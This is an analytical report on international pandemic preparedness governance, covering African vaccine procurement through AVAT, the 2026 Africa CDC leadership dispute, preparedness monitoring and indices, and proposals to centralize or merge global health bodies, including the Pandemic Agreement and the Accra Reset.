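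A later count in *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage* puts AVAT's share at 15 percent of the 860 million doses received by the end of 2023, or about 129 million doses. For that share to be right, AVAT would have had to supply nearly two-thirds of the doses that arrived in 2023. A change in how countries classified their doses may explain part of the increase.

### Doses filled in South Africa

Aspen's factory in Gqeberha imported the vaccine's active ingredient, diluted it, filled the vials and packaged them. Aspen worked on contract and had limited rights to decide where the doses went, according to MSF's *J&J's slow vaccine delivery stagnates South Africa's vaccination rollout*.

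In August 2021 the New York Times reported that millions of these doses were going to Europe. Devex's *Europe receiving 10M COVID-19 vaccine doses produced in South Africa* put the number at 10 million, more than the 6.4 million that AVAT expected to ship to African countries that month. The exports were hard to defend when Africa had so little vaccine, but they were not a secret breach of Johnson & Johnson's deal with AVAT. The company had announced in March that Aspen would also supply other parts of the world.

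Ramaphosa raised the matter with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, on 27 August. Days later, Masiyiwa announced that Aspen's output would stay in Africa and that Europe would return millions of doses still in warehouses, according to AP's *Vaccines made in South Africa to stay in Africa, says envoy* (2021). Fatima Hassan, a South African health activist, credited journalists and civil society. Hassan said in Health Policy Watch's *Europe Agrees to Return Millions of Imported Johnson & Johnson Vaccines* that most governments had been "caught napping".

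Contamination was a more basic threat to supply. Aspen had to destroy about 30 million finished doses because an American supplier, Emergent BioSolutions, had sent it a contaminated ingredient, according to African Business' *30 million Johnson&Johnson vaccines destroyed in South Africa* (2021). Some of those doses might have gone to other continents, but the loss was larger than AVAT's deliveries to WHO's African Region in all of 2021. An agreement to keep finished vials in Africa could not have prevented this loss, because the failure happened earlier, at a factory in the United States.

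### Manufacturing and pooled purchasing

Masiyiwa concluded from these events that Africa could rely only on "what is happening on our continent", according to Devex's *South Africa's Aspen to boost COVID-19 vaccine manufacturing, says AU*. African leaders want to raise the continent's vaccine manufacturing capacity from less than 1 percent to 60 percent by 2040.

Johnson & Johnson later licensed Aspen to sell the vaccine under Aspen's own brand, Aspenovax, to African governments, AVAT and COVAX. This gave Aspen more control over sales, but Johnson & Johnson still supplied the active ingredient. The 2040 target therefore means little unless it distinguishes filling vials from producing the active ingredient.

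New factories also need customers between pandemics. Pooled purchasing could help by combining many small national orders into one that a manufacturer can plan for. Africa CDC now has an African Pooled Procurement Mechanism. In September 2026, the Accra Reset, an initiative launched by Ghana's president, recommended regional manufacturing and purchasing coalitions. Such schemes will be hard to sustain if local vaccines cost more than imports, because each government can save money by importing instead.

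### Insurance or duplication?

Supporters of regional bodies see them as a backup in case the global system fails. Ojiako argues that AVAT gave African institutions control over how they used outside money and made them less dependent on unpredictable aid. AVAT's contract also did not depend on the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main early supplier.

But AVAT did little to fill the gap when COVAX lost that supplier. Between April and July 2021, WHO's African Region received only about 1 to 2 million doses a week, and AVAT's purchased doses did not start arriving until August. Before then, the task team had distributed about 925,000 donated AstraZeneca doses to 13 countries, and Africa CDC had moved doses from countries that could not use them to others that could. These doses helped but were far too few to replace the missing supply. AVAT was a sensible backup, but it started too late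 and shared too many weak points with the global system, including dependence on foreign ingredients and on the manufacturer from which COVAX was also buying.

Africa CDC also depends on outside funding. Its member states pay for only 37 of its 620 staff, and outside partners fund the rest, according to Africa CDC's *An African Institution Will Not Be Put On Trial By Anonymous Sources* (2026). Cuts by donors that support both Africa CDC and WHO would therefore weaken both agencies.

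Critics worry that two health agencies will duplicate each other's work and compete. The evidence from vaccine buying is mixed. AVAT and COVAX both ordered from Johnson & Johnson, so some of AVAT's doses might have reached Africa through COVAX anyway. But both used UNICEF for deliveries, and in November 2021 they jointly asked donors to stop sending vaccines that were about to expire.

Overlap between agencies is riskier when they lead a response, because field teams need one plan. Africa CDC and WHO have tried to avoid rival plans. In 2025, African heads of state called for the cholera response to be coordinated under the agencies' "joint leadership", according to a text carried by allAfrica. Joint leadership can work well while the agencies agree, but it doesn't settle who decides when they disagree.

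### The leadership dispute of 2026

Africa CDC's leadership was in dispute by late 2026. Its head, Jean Kaseya, is seeking a second term after his four-year term ends in February 2027. Cullinan (2026), in *Africa CDC Head Pushes For Reappointment Amid Allegations Of Intimidation, 'Extravagant' Spending*, reported allegations that he had threatened diplomats, intimidated staff and spent lavishly. The article drew on 12 sources, mostly current or former staff, who stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals. It also cited a letter from the African Union's external auditors listing 49 weaknesses in financial management.

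Africa CDC rejected the article as politically motivated. It said that Kaseya had never faced disciplinary proceedings, that he was rated "outstanding" in his April 2026 appraisal, and that the auditors had given Africa CDC's 2025 accounts their highest opinion. Both descriptions of the audit can be true, because auditors can find accounts reliable and still criticize the procedures behind them. The allegations about Kaseya's conduct remain unproven.

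An earlier dispute showed the limits of the agency's autonomy. Kaseya tried to recall several regional directors to headquarters, but the chairperson of the African Union Commission overturned the decision, according to Africa Intelligence's *Head of AU health body sparks fresh internal crisis* (2026). By September, three of the directors faced recall after all and were contesting it (Africa Intelligence's *AU health body crisis deepens as criticism of director mounts*, 2026). Africa CDC says the chairperson, who still supervises its administration and finances, made the final decision.

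A new governing board met on 22 and 23 November but could not agree whether to reappoint Kaseya, according to Cullinan's *Africa CDC Board Unable To Agree On Reappointment Of Director-General* (2026). Only health ministers can vote on the board, and North Africa had not yet filled its two seats. In Africa CDC's *Statement of the Governing Board of the Africa Centres for Disease Control* (2026), the board said that the allegations had not prompted its request for more documents.

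In *Africa CDC Staff 'Under Pressure' To Sign A Letter In Support Of Director-General*, Cullinan (2026) reported on 1 December that a senior official had threatened not to renew the contracts of staff who refused to sign a letter backing Kaseya. The letter described signing as voluntary and asked the board to survey staff confidentially.

The dispute comes while Africa CDC is coordinating the regional response to an Ebola epidemic that has killed close to 6,000 people, according to Africa Confidential's *Kaseya's second term at the CDC hangs in the balance* (2026). The board plans to make its recommendation before 15 December. A committee of heads of state will then consider it, and then the African Union's Assembly will.

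## Monitoring whether the world is prepared

The complaints about Africa CDC became public through staff, auditors and journalists. Independent checks on whether a health agency could do its job in a crisis are rare. In pandemic policy, monitoring means checking whether states and institutions are ready, ideally before an emergency. It is separate from surveillance and from accountability, which means holding someone responsible for acting on what the monitors find.

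Monitoring takes four main forms:

- **Self-reporting:** a government scores its own capacities.
- **External evaluation:** outside experts score them.
- **Peer review:** governments examine one another.
- **Independent political oversight:** a panel of senior figures assesses the whole system and presses leaders to fix it.

### Self-assessments, evaluations and rankings

The IHR require every state to send WHO an annual self-assessment. In 2024, 99 percent of the 196 states did so, according to the Independent Panel's *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025). But officials may overstate their country's capacities because they fear embarrassment, or understate them to attract aid.

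The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary review in which outside experts and national officials together score a country's capacities. Countries are supposed to have one every four or five years, which would mean about 40 to 50 a year worldwide, but only 19 took place in 2024. That year, countries also held 33 simulation exercises and 13 after-action reviews, which examine how a government handled a real outbreak.

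Countries are meant to turn the findings of a JEE into a funded national action plan. By 2019, 59 countries had completed such a plan, but in 2024 the Independent Panel could identify only nine whose plan was still in its implementation period. WHO's oversight committee had concluded in December 2019 that it was unclear whether the evaluations and plans were strengthening countries' capacities.

WHO has also introduced a peer review, the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, but governments have been slow to accept it.

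The Global Health Security Index is an external evaluation that does not need a government's cooperation. Its creators published it in October 2019 after more than two years of work. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, it scores countries in six categories: prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and vulnerability to biological threats.

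### The warning of September 2019

The GPMB works at the political level. In 2019 it had 15 members, led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of WHO, and Elhadj As Sy, head of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. Its job was to assess the world's defences, identify gaps and lobby leaders to close them.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk*, published on 18 September 2019, warned of "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world's economy. Wuhan announced its cluster of pneumonia cases 104 days later.

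The board later wrote in *State of the World's Preparedness* (2023) that its prediction "could not have been more accurate". The board was right about the type of pathogen and the lack of preparation. But it had given no date or probability, and had described a deadlier pandemic than COVID-19, which killed an estimated 28 million people. The warning was not new. The board had reviewed the recommendations that experts made after the H1N1 pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, and found that many had been carried out poorly or not at all.

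The 2019 report called for seven urgent actions and set measurable goals for September 2020. Progress on four of those goals was slow or partial:

| Goal for September 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Options for sharing genetic sequences, samples and countermeasures for pathogens other than influenza | States were still negotiating the PABS system in October 2026. |
| $100 million a year for WHO's Contingency Fund | The fund received $353 million in total between 2015 and 2025. |
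| Higher contributions from WHO's members | States raised membership fees only after the deadline, including by 20 percent in 2025. |
| Intermediate triggers for international action before a PHEIC | States rejected an "early action alert" when they negotiated the 2024 IHR amendments. |

### Why the warning changed so little

The board had almost no chance of preventing COVID-19, because governments could not have built laboratories or vaccine factories in 104 days. Many of its requests also went unmet for years afterwards, which is harder to explain.

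The board's lack of power is probably the main reason. It had no grants to give and no say over anyone's budget. The Independent Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) adds that the board was short of money and had no mandate to report to the World Health Assembly, the World Bank's governing bodies or the UN. The institutions that controlled funding therefore never had to respond to its findings.

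The board's independence was also open to question because the institutions it assessed included its founders, WHO and the World Bank. WHO hosted the secretariat that wrote the 2019 report, but Germany and three private organizations funded the secretariat, and board members served in a personal capacity.

There is little evidence that these ties softened the board's conclusions. In its 2019 report, the board made demands of both WHO and the World Bank. A year later, it found that the UN had struggled to lead during the pandemic and called for a summit to agree on a new international framework, according to Devex's *high level body calls for new global health emergency framework*. A fully independent board might have been more credible in assessing WHO and the Bank, but it would still have had to persuade governments to spend money.

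The UN held its first high-level meeting on pandemics in 2023. The meeting's declaration acknowledged only a "need for governments to strengthen monitoring systems". Johnson Sirleaf and Clark (2025), in *The power to lead for a safer world*, call the declaration's commitment to accountability perhaps its weakest element. They co-chair the Independent Panel, which has campaigned for stronger monitoring.

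### Did the scores predict how countries would fare?

COVID-19 was the first global test of the scores, and the early results were poor. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both sets of scores with countries' detection response times and deaths, and found no correlation with either. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reviews published studies, most of which also found that the index did not predict how well countries fared. In several, countries with higher scores had more deaths.

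Defenders of the index reply that the results change once researchers correct for under-reporting and age. Both corrections are reasonable. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites figures showing that health authorities worldwide detected only about 7 percent of infections, and that true deaths were at least three times the reported number. The study found that better-prepared countries had more complete data, so they could appear to have done worse partly because they counted more of their dead. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

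The timing of a study matters too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with deaths per person in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. These countries have fairly similar age structures and mostly good death records, so the usual distortions should be smaller. The correlation still changed direction over time. (A value of 1 would mean that deaths rose exactly in line with scores, and −1 that they fell exactly in line.)

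| Period | Correlation between index score and deaths per person |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |

One likely explanation is that early deaths depended heavily on where the virus happened to arrive first, while a country's health system and vaccination campaign mattered more later. A correlation of −0.55 means the scores accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in death rates. The correlation does not prove that preparedness saved lives, because richer countries tend to score higher and can also afford better care.

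*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found a partly similar pattern among American states, using two other preparedness indices. It divided March to December 2020 into three periods. In the first, states with higher scores on either index reported more COVID-19 deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one of the indices had lower excess mortality (deaths above the normal level). The scores may therefore better predict how a place copes over a long pandemic than how it handles the first wave.

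The scores also leave out much of what determines whether people can protect themselves. The GPMB said in 2020 that existing measures of preparedness were "not predictive" and should cover areas outside the health sector, such as social protection. The PRIME Commission, a research project run by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet*, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 after studying 20 countries. It found that official plans failed people who lived in crowded housing, could not afford to stop working or distrusted the authorities (Cullinan, 2026, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*). In Indonesia, people without a national identity number could not get vaccinated.

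The commission found that countries with universal health coverage, social protection and trusted institutions did better, among them New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan. Case studies cannot show how much each factor contributed, and New Zealand also benefited from being a remote island country. But they suggest asking about health coverage, social protection and trust, which a checklist of laboratories and emergency plans would miss.

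### The board's verdict in 2026

On 18 May 2026, three days after Congo declared an Ebola outbreak, the GPMB reported that the world was "not safer from pandemics" after a decade of investment. New initiatives had improved some aspects of preparedness, but growing geopolitical division, ecological disruption and global travel were offsetting the gains. Development aid was also falling to levels last seen in 2009.

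The board's clearest evidence is about access to vaccines. COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach affected low-income countries, and mpox vaccines took longer. The mpox delay is harder to excuse, because a vaccine already existed when the outbreak began.

The broader claim that risk is outpacing investment is more of a judgement. Risk and investment have no common unit, and the 2026 report focuses on the impact of past emergencies, which is only one of the three parts of the board's monitoring framework. A decade also includes few international emergencies, which makes a trend hard to identify.

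### The case for a federated system

The Independent Panel published its own proposals the same month, based on desk research and interviews with more than 15 policymakers, practitioners and academics. The Independent Panel argues that countries spend too much effort reporting upwards to global bodies and get too little useful information in return. It wants a federated system, in which each level has its own job:

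| Level | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| National | Test whether systems work, through simulations and reviews of real outbreaks, and use the results to set budgets |
| Regional | Adapt global standards, organize peer review among neighbours and look for threats that cross borders |
| Global | Assess pandemic risk, track money and promises, and check whether bodies such as WHO, Gavi and the Pandemic Fund are ready |

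The Panel's interviewees complained that current tools mostly check whether plans exist. One alternative is the 7-1-7 target, which measures whether a country detects an outbreak within seven days, reports it within one day and responds effectively within another seven. The results are harder to exaggerate than a self-assigned score, but the target can only be applied where there has been an outbreak.

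The Panel also wants monitoring to influence spending. A pandemic finance official told it that a JEE is "super useful" but that implementing the results is "another story". The Pandemic Fund has begun to use a measure that combines a country's hazards, vulnerabilities and capacities to decide where grants are most needed. The Panel also sees a need for regular global scientific assessments of pandemic risk, and has suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model.

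The proposal for regional peer review is based on the idea that leaders listen more to their neighbours than to a global body. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from interviews. Neighbours may also avoid criticizing one another in public. The Panel acknowledges that regional monitoring is badly underfunded.

Making monitoring both effective and acceptable to governments will also be difficult. *The current state of Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response monitoring* (2026), a survey by the Independent Panel, found that most respondents favoured a mechanism to monitor pandemic risk. The principles that emerged included accountability and "a non-punitive approach". Leaders can ignore a bad result if it has no consequences, but they have a reason to hide problems if it loses them money or trade. The Panel proposes relying more on incentives, such as technical support and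 access to finance. This resembles the proposals to compensate countries that report outbreaks early.

### What will replace the board

The World Health Summit scheduled the presentation of the GPMB's closing report for 12 October 2026, as the board's mandate drew to a close (*Launch of the GPMB Capstone Insights Report*). The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the 100 Days Mission, is due to close in early 2027.

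The GPMB has called for a permanent, independent monitor. In its *2025 Implementation report Visual summary* (2026), the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat backed a single consolidated framework and hoped that the UN's September 2026 meeting on pandemics would endorse one. The Independent Panel wanted the meeting to start a time-limited process to design the framework.

The draft declaration for that meeting was much less ambitious. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), dated 28 July, asked WHO to lead a review of existing monitoring tools and consolidate them where appropriate. It also called for stronger monitoring "driven by country priorities", but did not create an independent body. Most later changes to the text were minor, according to Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting*.

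The General Assembly adopted the declaration on the day scheduled for the launch of the board's closing report. An alliance that the Independent Panel helped to convene welcomed the vote but said the text contained "few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments", as Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*. Countries will review their progress in about two years, according to the alliance's statement in allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026). The July draft had proposed a review in about four years.

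The Pandemic Agreement could eventually provide a more permanent arrangement. But its members would not set up a mechanism to support implementation until their second conference, which the Independent Panel expects six years after the agreement takes effect. Even if the agreement took effect in 2028, the mechanism would not exist until 2034. It would also be non-binding and rely on countries' own reports.

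To fill the gap, the Panel proposes a transitional monitor with substantial funding of its own. It would report to the World Health Assembly, the UN General Assembly and the World Bank's governing bodies, which the GPMB had no mandate to do. Governments would then have a formal occasion to discuss its warnings, though they could still refuse to pay for what it recommended.

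## Proposals to centralize or merge the system

A monitor can report that agencies work badly together, but it cannot make them cooperate. Since 2021, reformers have proposed that governments go further by putting a political body above the agencies, agreeing on binding rules that connect their work, or merging some of the agencies.

### A council of leaders and a finance board

In May 2021 the Independent Panel recommended a Global Health Threats Council of presidents and prime ministers. The UN General Assembly would create it, and it would include leaders from each of the UN's regional groups, as Panel members explained in Think Global Health. The Council would keep leaders' attention on pandemics between outbreaks, hold governments to account and allocate money from a new international fund. In *The global architecture for pandemic preparedness and response* (2021), the Panel presented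 the Council as part of a package that also included a stronger WHO and a treaty.

The Panel wanted heads of government involved because health ministers do not control trade, borders or national budgets. David Miliband, a Panel member, argued that only heads of state could put enough pressure on one another to act in time, citing the inaction of February 2020, according to Nation Thailand's *G-20 announces new global body to respond to future pandemics* (2021).

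A month later, the G20 High Level Independent Panel, made up mainly of economic and financial experts, proposed a second body. Its report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), describes a Global Health Threats Board, loosely modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis to contain risks to the financial system. The new board would check that preparedness had enough money, clarify which international body did which job and track each country's progress. The panel also supported the Council and expected the two bodies to work together.

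| | Global Health Threats Council | Global Health Threats Board |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Independent Panel, May 2021 | G20 panel, June 2021 |
| Members | Heads of state and government, with civil society and private sector representatives | Health and finance ministers, heads of regional organizations |
| Main task | Political commitment and accountability | Financial oversight and division of work among agencies |
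| Link to money | Would allocate money from a new fund | One of its committees could run a fund of $10 billion a year |
| Outcome | Never created | Replaced by a G20 task force |

The Council failed partly because no group of governments championed it. Clark and Sirleaf, the Panel's former co-chairs, add in their progress report *No Time to Gamble* (2024) that many governments wrongly assumed the Council had to be in New York. Some feared it would weaken WHO, and small delegations might have struggled to staff another body.

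Critics also had a legal objection. An article in Think Global Health argued that the Council would almost certainly claim some of the authority WHO has under its constitution. It would also bring health decisions into a forum dominated by foreign ministries and security disputes. Clark had told Devex that the Council was meant to help WHO, partly by holding countries to WHO's preparedness targets (Devex's *Helen Clark*). The concern was still reasonable, because a council that allocated money would have had real influence over the agencies. WHO's Director-General, Tedros, preferred a council of leaders tied to WHO, and made this the first of ten proposals he put forward for discussion in 2023 (Cullinan 2023, *WHO Proposes High-Level Global Council to Guide Future Health Emergencies*).

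The same critics thought the Council was no longer necessary because the Pandemic Fund would provide money and a treaty would provide accountability. That argument looks weaker now, since the fund has raised far less than its designers wanted and the treaty is not in force. A better reason to doubt the Council is that leaders showed little interest in pandemics. Only 13 heads of state or government took part in the UN's first high-level meeting on pandemics in 2023, and the Council would have little influence if leaders did not attend. The Panel now asks only for a less formal group of leaders, but in September 2025 Johnson Sirleaf and Clark still found sustained leadership "absent".

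The G20 board had more powerful supporters. Italy, which chaired the G20 in 2021, wanted a permanent board, and the American and Indonesian finance ministers wrote to other members in support of a joint forum. The European Union wanted both a board and a fund (Agence Europe's *G20 commits to help vaccinate at least 40% of world's population*). A Pan-European commission on health backed a similar board but resisted merging WHO with the UN's food and agriculture agency (Devex's *Commission pushes global health board, resists WHO-FAO merger*).

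Several emerging economies objected because they wanted to leave the matter to WHO, according to Focus 2030's *Overview of G20 2021 commitments* (2021). In an October 2021 compromise, the G20 created a Joint Finance-Health Task Force with no new money. Its secretariat is at WHO, and WHO's *G20 Joint Finance Health Task Force (JFHTF)* describes the task force as a platform for dialogue between ministries. The World Bank approved the Pandemic Fund in 2022, but without the fixed national contributions the G20 panel had proposed. By September 2025 the fund had received $2.25 billion in total, less than a quarter of what the panel wanted each year.

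### The Pandemic Agreement

A treaty would leave the agencies separate but give governments common obligations. On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It will bind only the countries that ratify it, once 60 have done so, and will not directly bind Gavi, CEPI or any manufacturer.

The Agreement covers prevention, health workers, research, manufacturing and supply. Several of its provisions respond to problems from COVID-19:

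- **Research contracts:** governments must develop policies on adding access conditions to the research they fund. CEPI had to negotiate such conditions contract by contract.
- **Supply:** WHO will convene a network to coordinate supply chains and logistics, so that partners do not have to build one during a pandemic, as they did with COVAX.
- **Technology:** governments must promote the sharing of manufacturing knowledge, but on terms that the owner accepts.

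Many of the Agreement's obligations depend on a country's laws and resources, so governments will have considerable freedom in carrying them out. The Agreement states that WHO gains no authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

Countries cannot yet sign the Agreement, because WHO's members must first adopt a separate annex on its most disputed part, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Under PABS, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return receive a share of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. If the Agreement took effect without the annex, poorer countries would take on new obligations before knowing what benefits they would receive.

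Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. In June, WHO published a joint appeal from Geneva and Brasília asking leaders to help complete it (*Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations*, 2026). The new deadline is the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

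Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, uses delegates' accounts to describe the September 2026 talks. Negotiators had moved closer on how to identify the pathogens that PABS covers, using both a list and a risk assessment for new threats. They had also broadly agreed that a country would identify a pathogen and assess the risk, notify WHO, and then provide samples and data through designated institutions, with a permanent identifier attached to each. But they had not agreed on whether countries would be legally obliged to follow these steps.

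Many governments, especially in richer countries, want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union worries that a government could otherwise keep a discovery to itself by claiming that there was no active risk. Other countries want to assess the risk first, because a new virus found in remote wildlife may pose no immediate danger to people. Both concerns are reasonable, and a short deadline for the risk assessment, like the one the IHR already set for outbreaks, might address them.

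The harder disagreement is about when countries receive the benefits. Some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but do not want to promise vaccines or other products at that stage. One delegate from a developing country said that without early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share samples and data. Mpox, for example, was an international emergency but not a pandemic, and vaccines took even longer to reach affected low-income countries than they had during COVID-19. If benefits began only with a pandemic emergency, PABS would not have guaranteed those countries any doses.

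Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the Agreement will not take effect soon. Johnson Sirleaf and Clark want 60 ratifications within two years of the annex's adoption, or by 2029, but they warned in 2024 that ratification could take three years or more. Until the Agreement takes effect, countries will have to rely on the IHR, which contain no comparable system for sharing vaccines.

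### The UN declaration and the objections

Governments also tried to agree on a political declaration, which would be quicker to adopt than a treaty but would not bind anyone. They planned to approve it by consensus at a UN meeting on 25 September 2026. The United States and a few other countries objected, so the General Assembly voted instead. On 12 October it adopted the declaration by 153 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to Global Issues.

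The declaration calls for closer cooperation and welcomes the Pandemic Agreement. The large majority shows that most governments still support the general aim, but it is little evidence that they will accept the burdens involved. Several governments that supported the text or let it pass had strong reservations about the commitments still under negotiation.

**Sovereignty.** Italy argued that the Agreement and the 2024 IHR amendments expand WHO's role beyond its constitution and intrude on national sovereignty (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). The United States made a similar argument when it rejected the amendments. It opposed the UN declaration for different reasons, objecting to "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and to references to the unfinished PABS talks.

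The Agreement explicitly rules out giving WHO the power to take over national decisions in an emergency, so the claim that WHO could do this is weak. The July draft of the United Nations declaration also recognized that states "bear the primary responsibility" for their people's health. A government can still reasonably object that a treaty limits its future choices, especially if it would have to share samples or data on a fixed schedule. But any treaty that improves on voluntary cooperation must limit them to some extent.

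**Intellectual property.** The European Union supported the declaration's overall aim but said the text fell short of its goals. It objected to passages on compulsory licensing, which lets a government authorize production of a patented product without the owner's consent. It also insisted that companies share technology only voluntarily and on agreed terms. Germany made a similar point.

Companies may invest less in pandemic products if they expect to lose control of them. Voluntary deals can also work well, as Brazil's agreement with AstraZeneca did. But countries without factories or money to invest would have little to offer a company during a shortage, which is why many of them want firmer rules in advance.

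**Equity.** The African Group, represented by Burundi, strongly supported the declaration. Its main concern is the PABS annex, which could require African countries to share pathogens in return for uncertain benefits. They have good reason to insist on details, since COVAX also promised fair access to COVID-19 vaccines but could not deliver it in time.

Some academics think governments have exaggerated the danger of pandemics. Better laboratories detect outbreaks that would once have gone unnoticed, so a rise in recorded outbreaks does not prove that severe pandemics are becoming more common. These academics also fear that spending on preparedness will take money from work on malaria, tuberculosis, nutrition and sanitation, which matter more to health in many poor countries.

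They are right about detection, but the case for preparing does not depend on the risk rising. Clark and Sirleaf cite modelling that estimates a 50% chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 over 25 years. COVID-19 killed an estimated 28 million people, so this implies an average of about 560,000 deaths a year, close to the annual toll of malaria. If the true probability is a quarter as high, the average is still about 140,000. These figures are rough, but they suggest that preparing for pandemics deserves substantial spending even on sceptical assumptions.

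The critics' point about priorities is stronger. African populations are young, so a disease like COVID-19 threatens them less than it threatens Europeans. Malaria, by contrast, kills mostly young African children. If preparedness mainly protects richer and older populations, those populations should pay for most of it. The G20 panel shared part of this concern and wanted all the money it proposed to come on top of existing aid.

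### How the initiatives multiplied

Calls for mergers are mainly a response to the growth of global health initiatives, the funds and partnerships outside the main UN agencies. No agreed count exists, but one measure is a list of 14 bodies singled out for reform in September 2026 by the Accra Reset, the initiative of Ghana's president, John Mahama (Cullinan, 2026, *Accra Reset's Plan For Health Sovereignty Includes Closing Some Global Health Bodies*). The list includes one UN programme, UNAIDS.

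| Decade founded | Bodies on the list | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Global Polio Eradication Initiative | 1 |
| 1990s | UNAIDS, International Vaccine Institute, Roll Back Malaria, Medicines for Malaria Venture | 5 |
| 2000s | Gavi, TB Alliance, Stop TB, Global Fund, Drugs for Neglected Diseases Initiative, Unitaid | 11 |
| 2010s | Global Financing Facility, CEPI | 13 |
| 2020s | Pandemic Fund | 14 |

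The table shows only part of the growth because it leaves out bodies that have closed and many smaller ones. Only CEPI and the Pandemic Fund exist mainly to deal with epidemics. The argument over mergers is therefore largely about routine health aid, though Gavi, the Global Fund and Unitaid took on emergency roles during COVID-19.

Each global health body tends to have its own applications, reporting requirements and rules. According to the Accra Reset, this takes officials' time away from delivering care. Narrow mandates can also leave gaps. The Global Fund runs a large and efficient purchasing system, but only for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, so governments must buy products for diabetes or heart disease through other channels.

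But narrow mandates also help organizations raise money. Donors can see how many people an HIV programme has treated, whereas it is harder to show them what a general contribution to a health system achieved. If a merger made results harder to measure, the combined body might raise less than the separate organizations did in total.

### From the Lusaka Agenda to the Joint Task Force

Governments and the initiatives first tried to improve coordination without closing anything. The Lusaka Agenda of December 2023, the result of a 14-month review process, called for five shifts:

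1. Strengthen primary care and the wider health system.
2. Help countries move towards paying for their own health services.
3. Work together on reducing inequalities in health.
4. Make the initiatives' strategies and operations more coherent.
5. Coordinate research, products and regional manufacturing.

Gavi took part in the process and joined a task team on commitments, according to its reply in *Written Responses to Reimagining the Future of Global Health Initiatives Study* (2023). But the Agenda was not binding, and it left each initiative's board to decide its own changes. It gave reformers common aims but produced little visible change in the institutions. Almost three years later, Mahama wrote that reform debates had continued for years "with limited progress".

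Cuts in aid then made the question more urgent. External funding for health in Africa fell by almost 70 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to the Accra Reset's panel of 23 experts. In its report, which Mahama launched in New York in September 2026, the panel calls on global health bodies to "commit, collaborate, consolidate and close". It would start with the five that move the most money and supplies: Gavi, the Global Fund, the Global Financing Facility, the Pandemic Fund and Unitaid. It also questions the need for separate partnerships on single diseases and suggests considering mergers or closures among research bodies, including CEPI.

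Under the panel's proposal, institutions that close would wind down over five to ten years, with agreement at the start on who would take over each function. This would reduce the risk that a task disappears along with the body responsible for it. WHO would continue, as would bodies that provide humanitarian support or global public goods, meaning benefits that all countries share. CEPI's place on the list is debatable by that standard, because a vaccine against a new epidemic disease benefits many countries and few could develop one alone. The report also proposes a new independent accountability mechanism, which may add to the system that the plan is meant to simplify.

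African support for mergers may be narrower than the Accra Reset suggests. Think Global Health's *The Future of Global Health* reviewed 67 publications on reform and found that consolidating the initiatives accounted for only 6 percent of African authors' recommendations, the lowest share of any region. African authors most often wanted countries to have more control over decisions. The review suggests that donors' budgets may be driving the push for consolidation more than overlap in the countries concerned. The sample is small, limited to English and more than half opinion pieces, but it suggests that merging headquarters and shifting power to countries are separate goals.

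Other proposals are more cautious about merging, and one would split an existing organization. A commentary in *Nature Medicine* recommends merging the channels that finance health systems and simplifying those that buy medical products, according to the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research's *Countries in the driving seat* (2026). It acknowledges that few of the practical details have been worked out. Think Global Health's *Transforming the Global Health Ecosystem for a Healthier World in 2026* supports shared offices and support services, but warns that mergers help only when missions are compatible and bureaucracy does not grow. Clark and Sirleaf suggest that governments might split WHO in two, creating a new organization for emergency operations, because that work now overshadows WHO's technical role. Reviewers rejected this option after the West African Ebola epidemic, partly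 because it would separate emergency response from WHO's expertise.

The official reform process cannot decide among these options. When the World Health Assembly set up the Joint Task Force in May 2026, it ruled out proposals for "revisions to organizational mandates" and for "specific mergers or consolidations", as Health Policy Watch's *WHA Advances Global Health Architecture Reform* reports. Each organization's governing body makes those decisions. The Task Force can suggest how to align the agencies' work with the functions countries need, improve coordination and make financing more predictable.

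China and Germany chair the Task Force, which works by consensus. Its members, as listed by WHO, include 14 government representatives and senior officials from the agencies, including Nishtar of Gavi. The agencies know the system well and will have to carry out any changes, but they have an interest in keeping their own roles. One seat is meant for a regional health organization, but WHO's list of appointed members does not include one.

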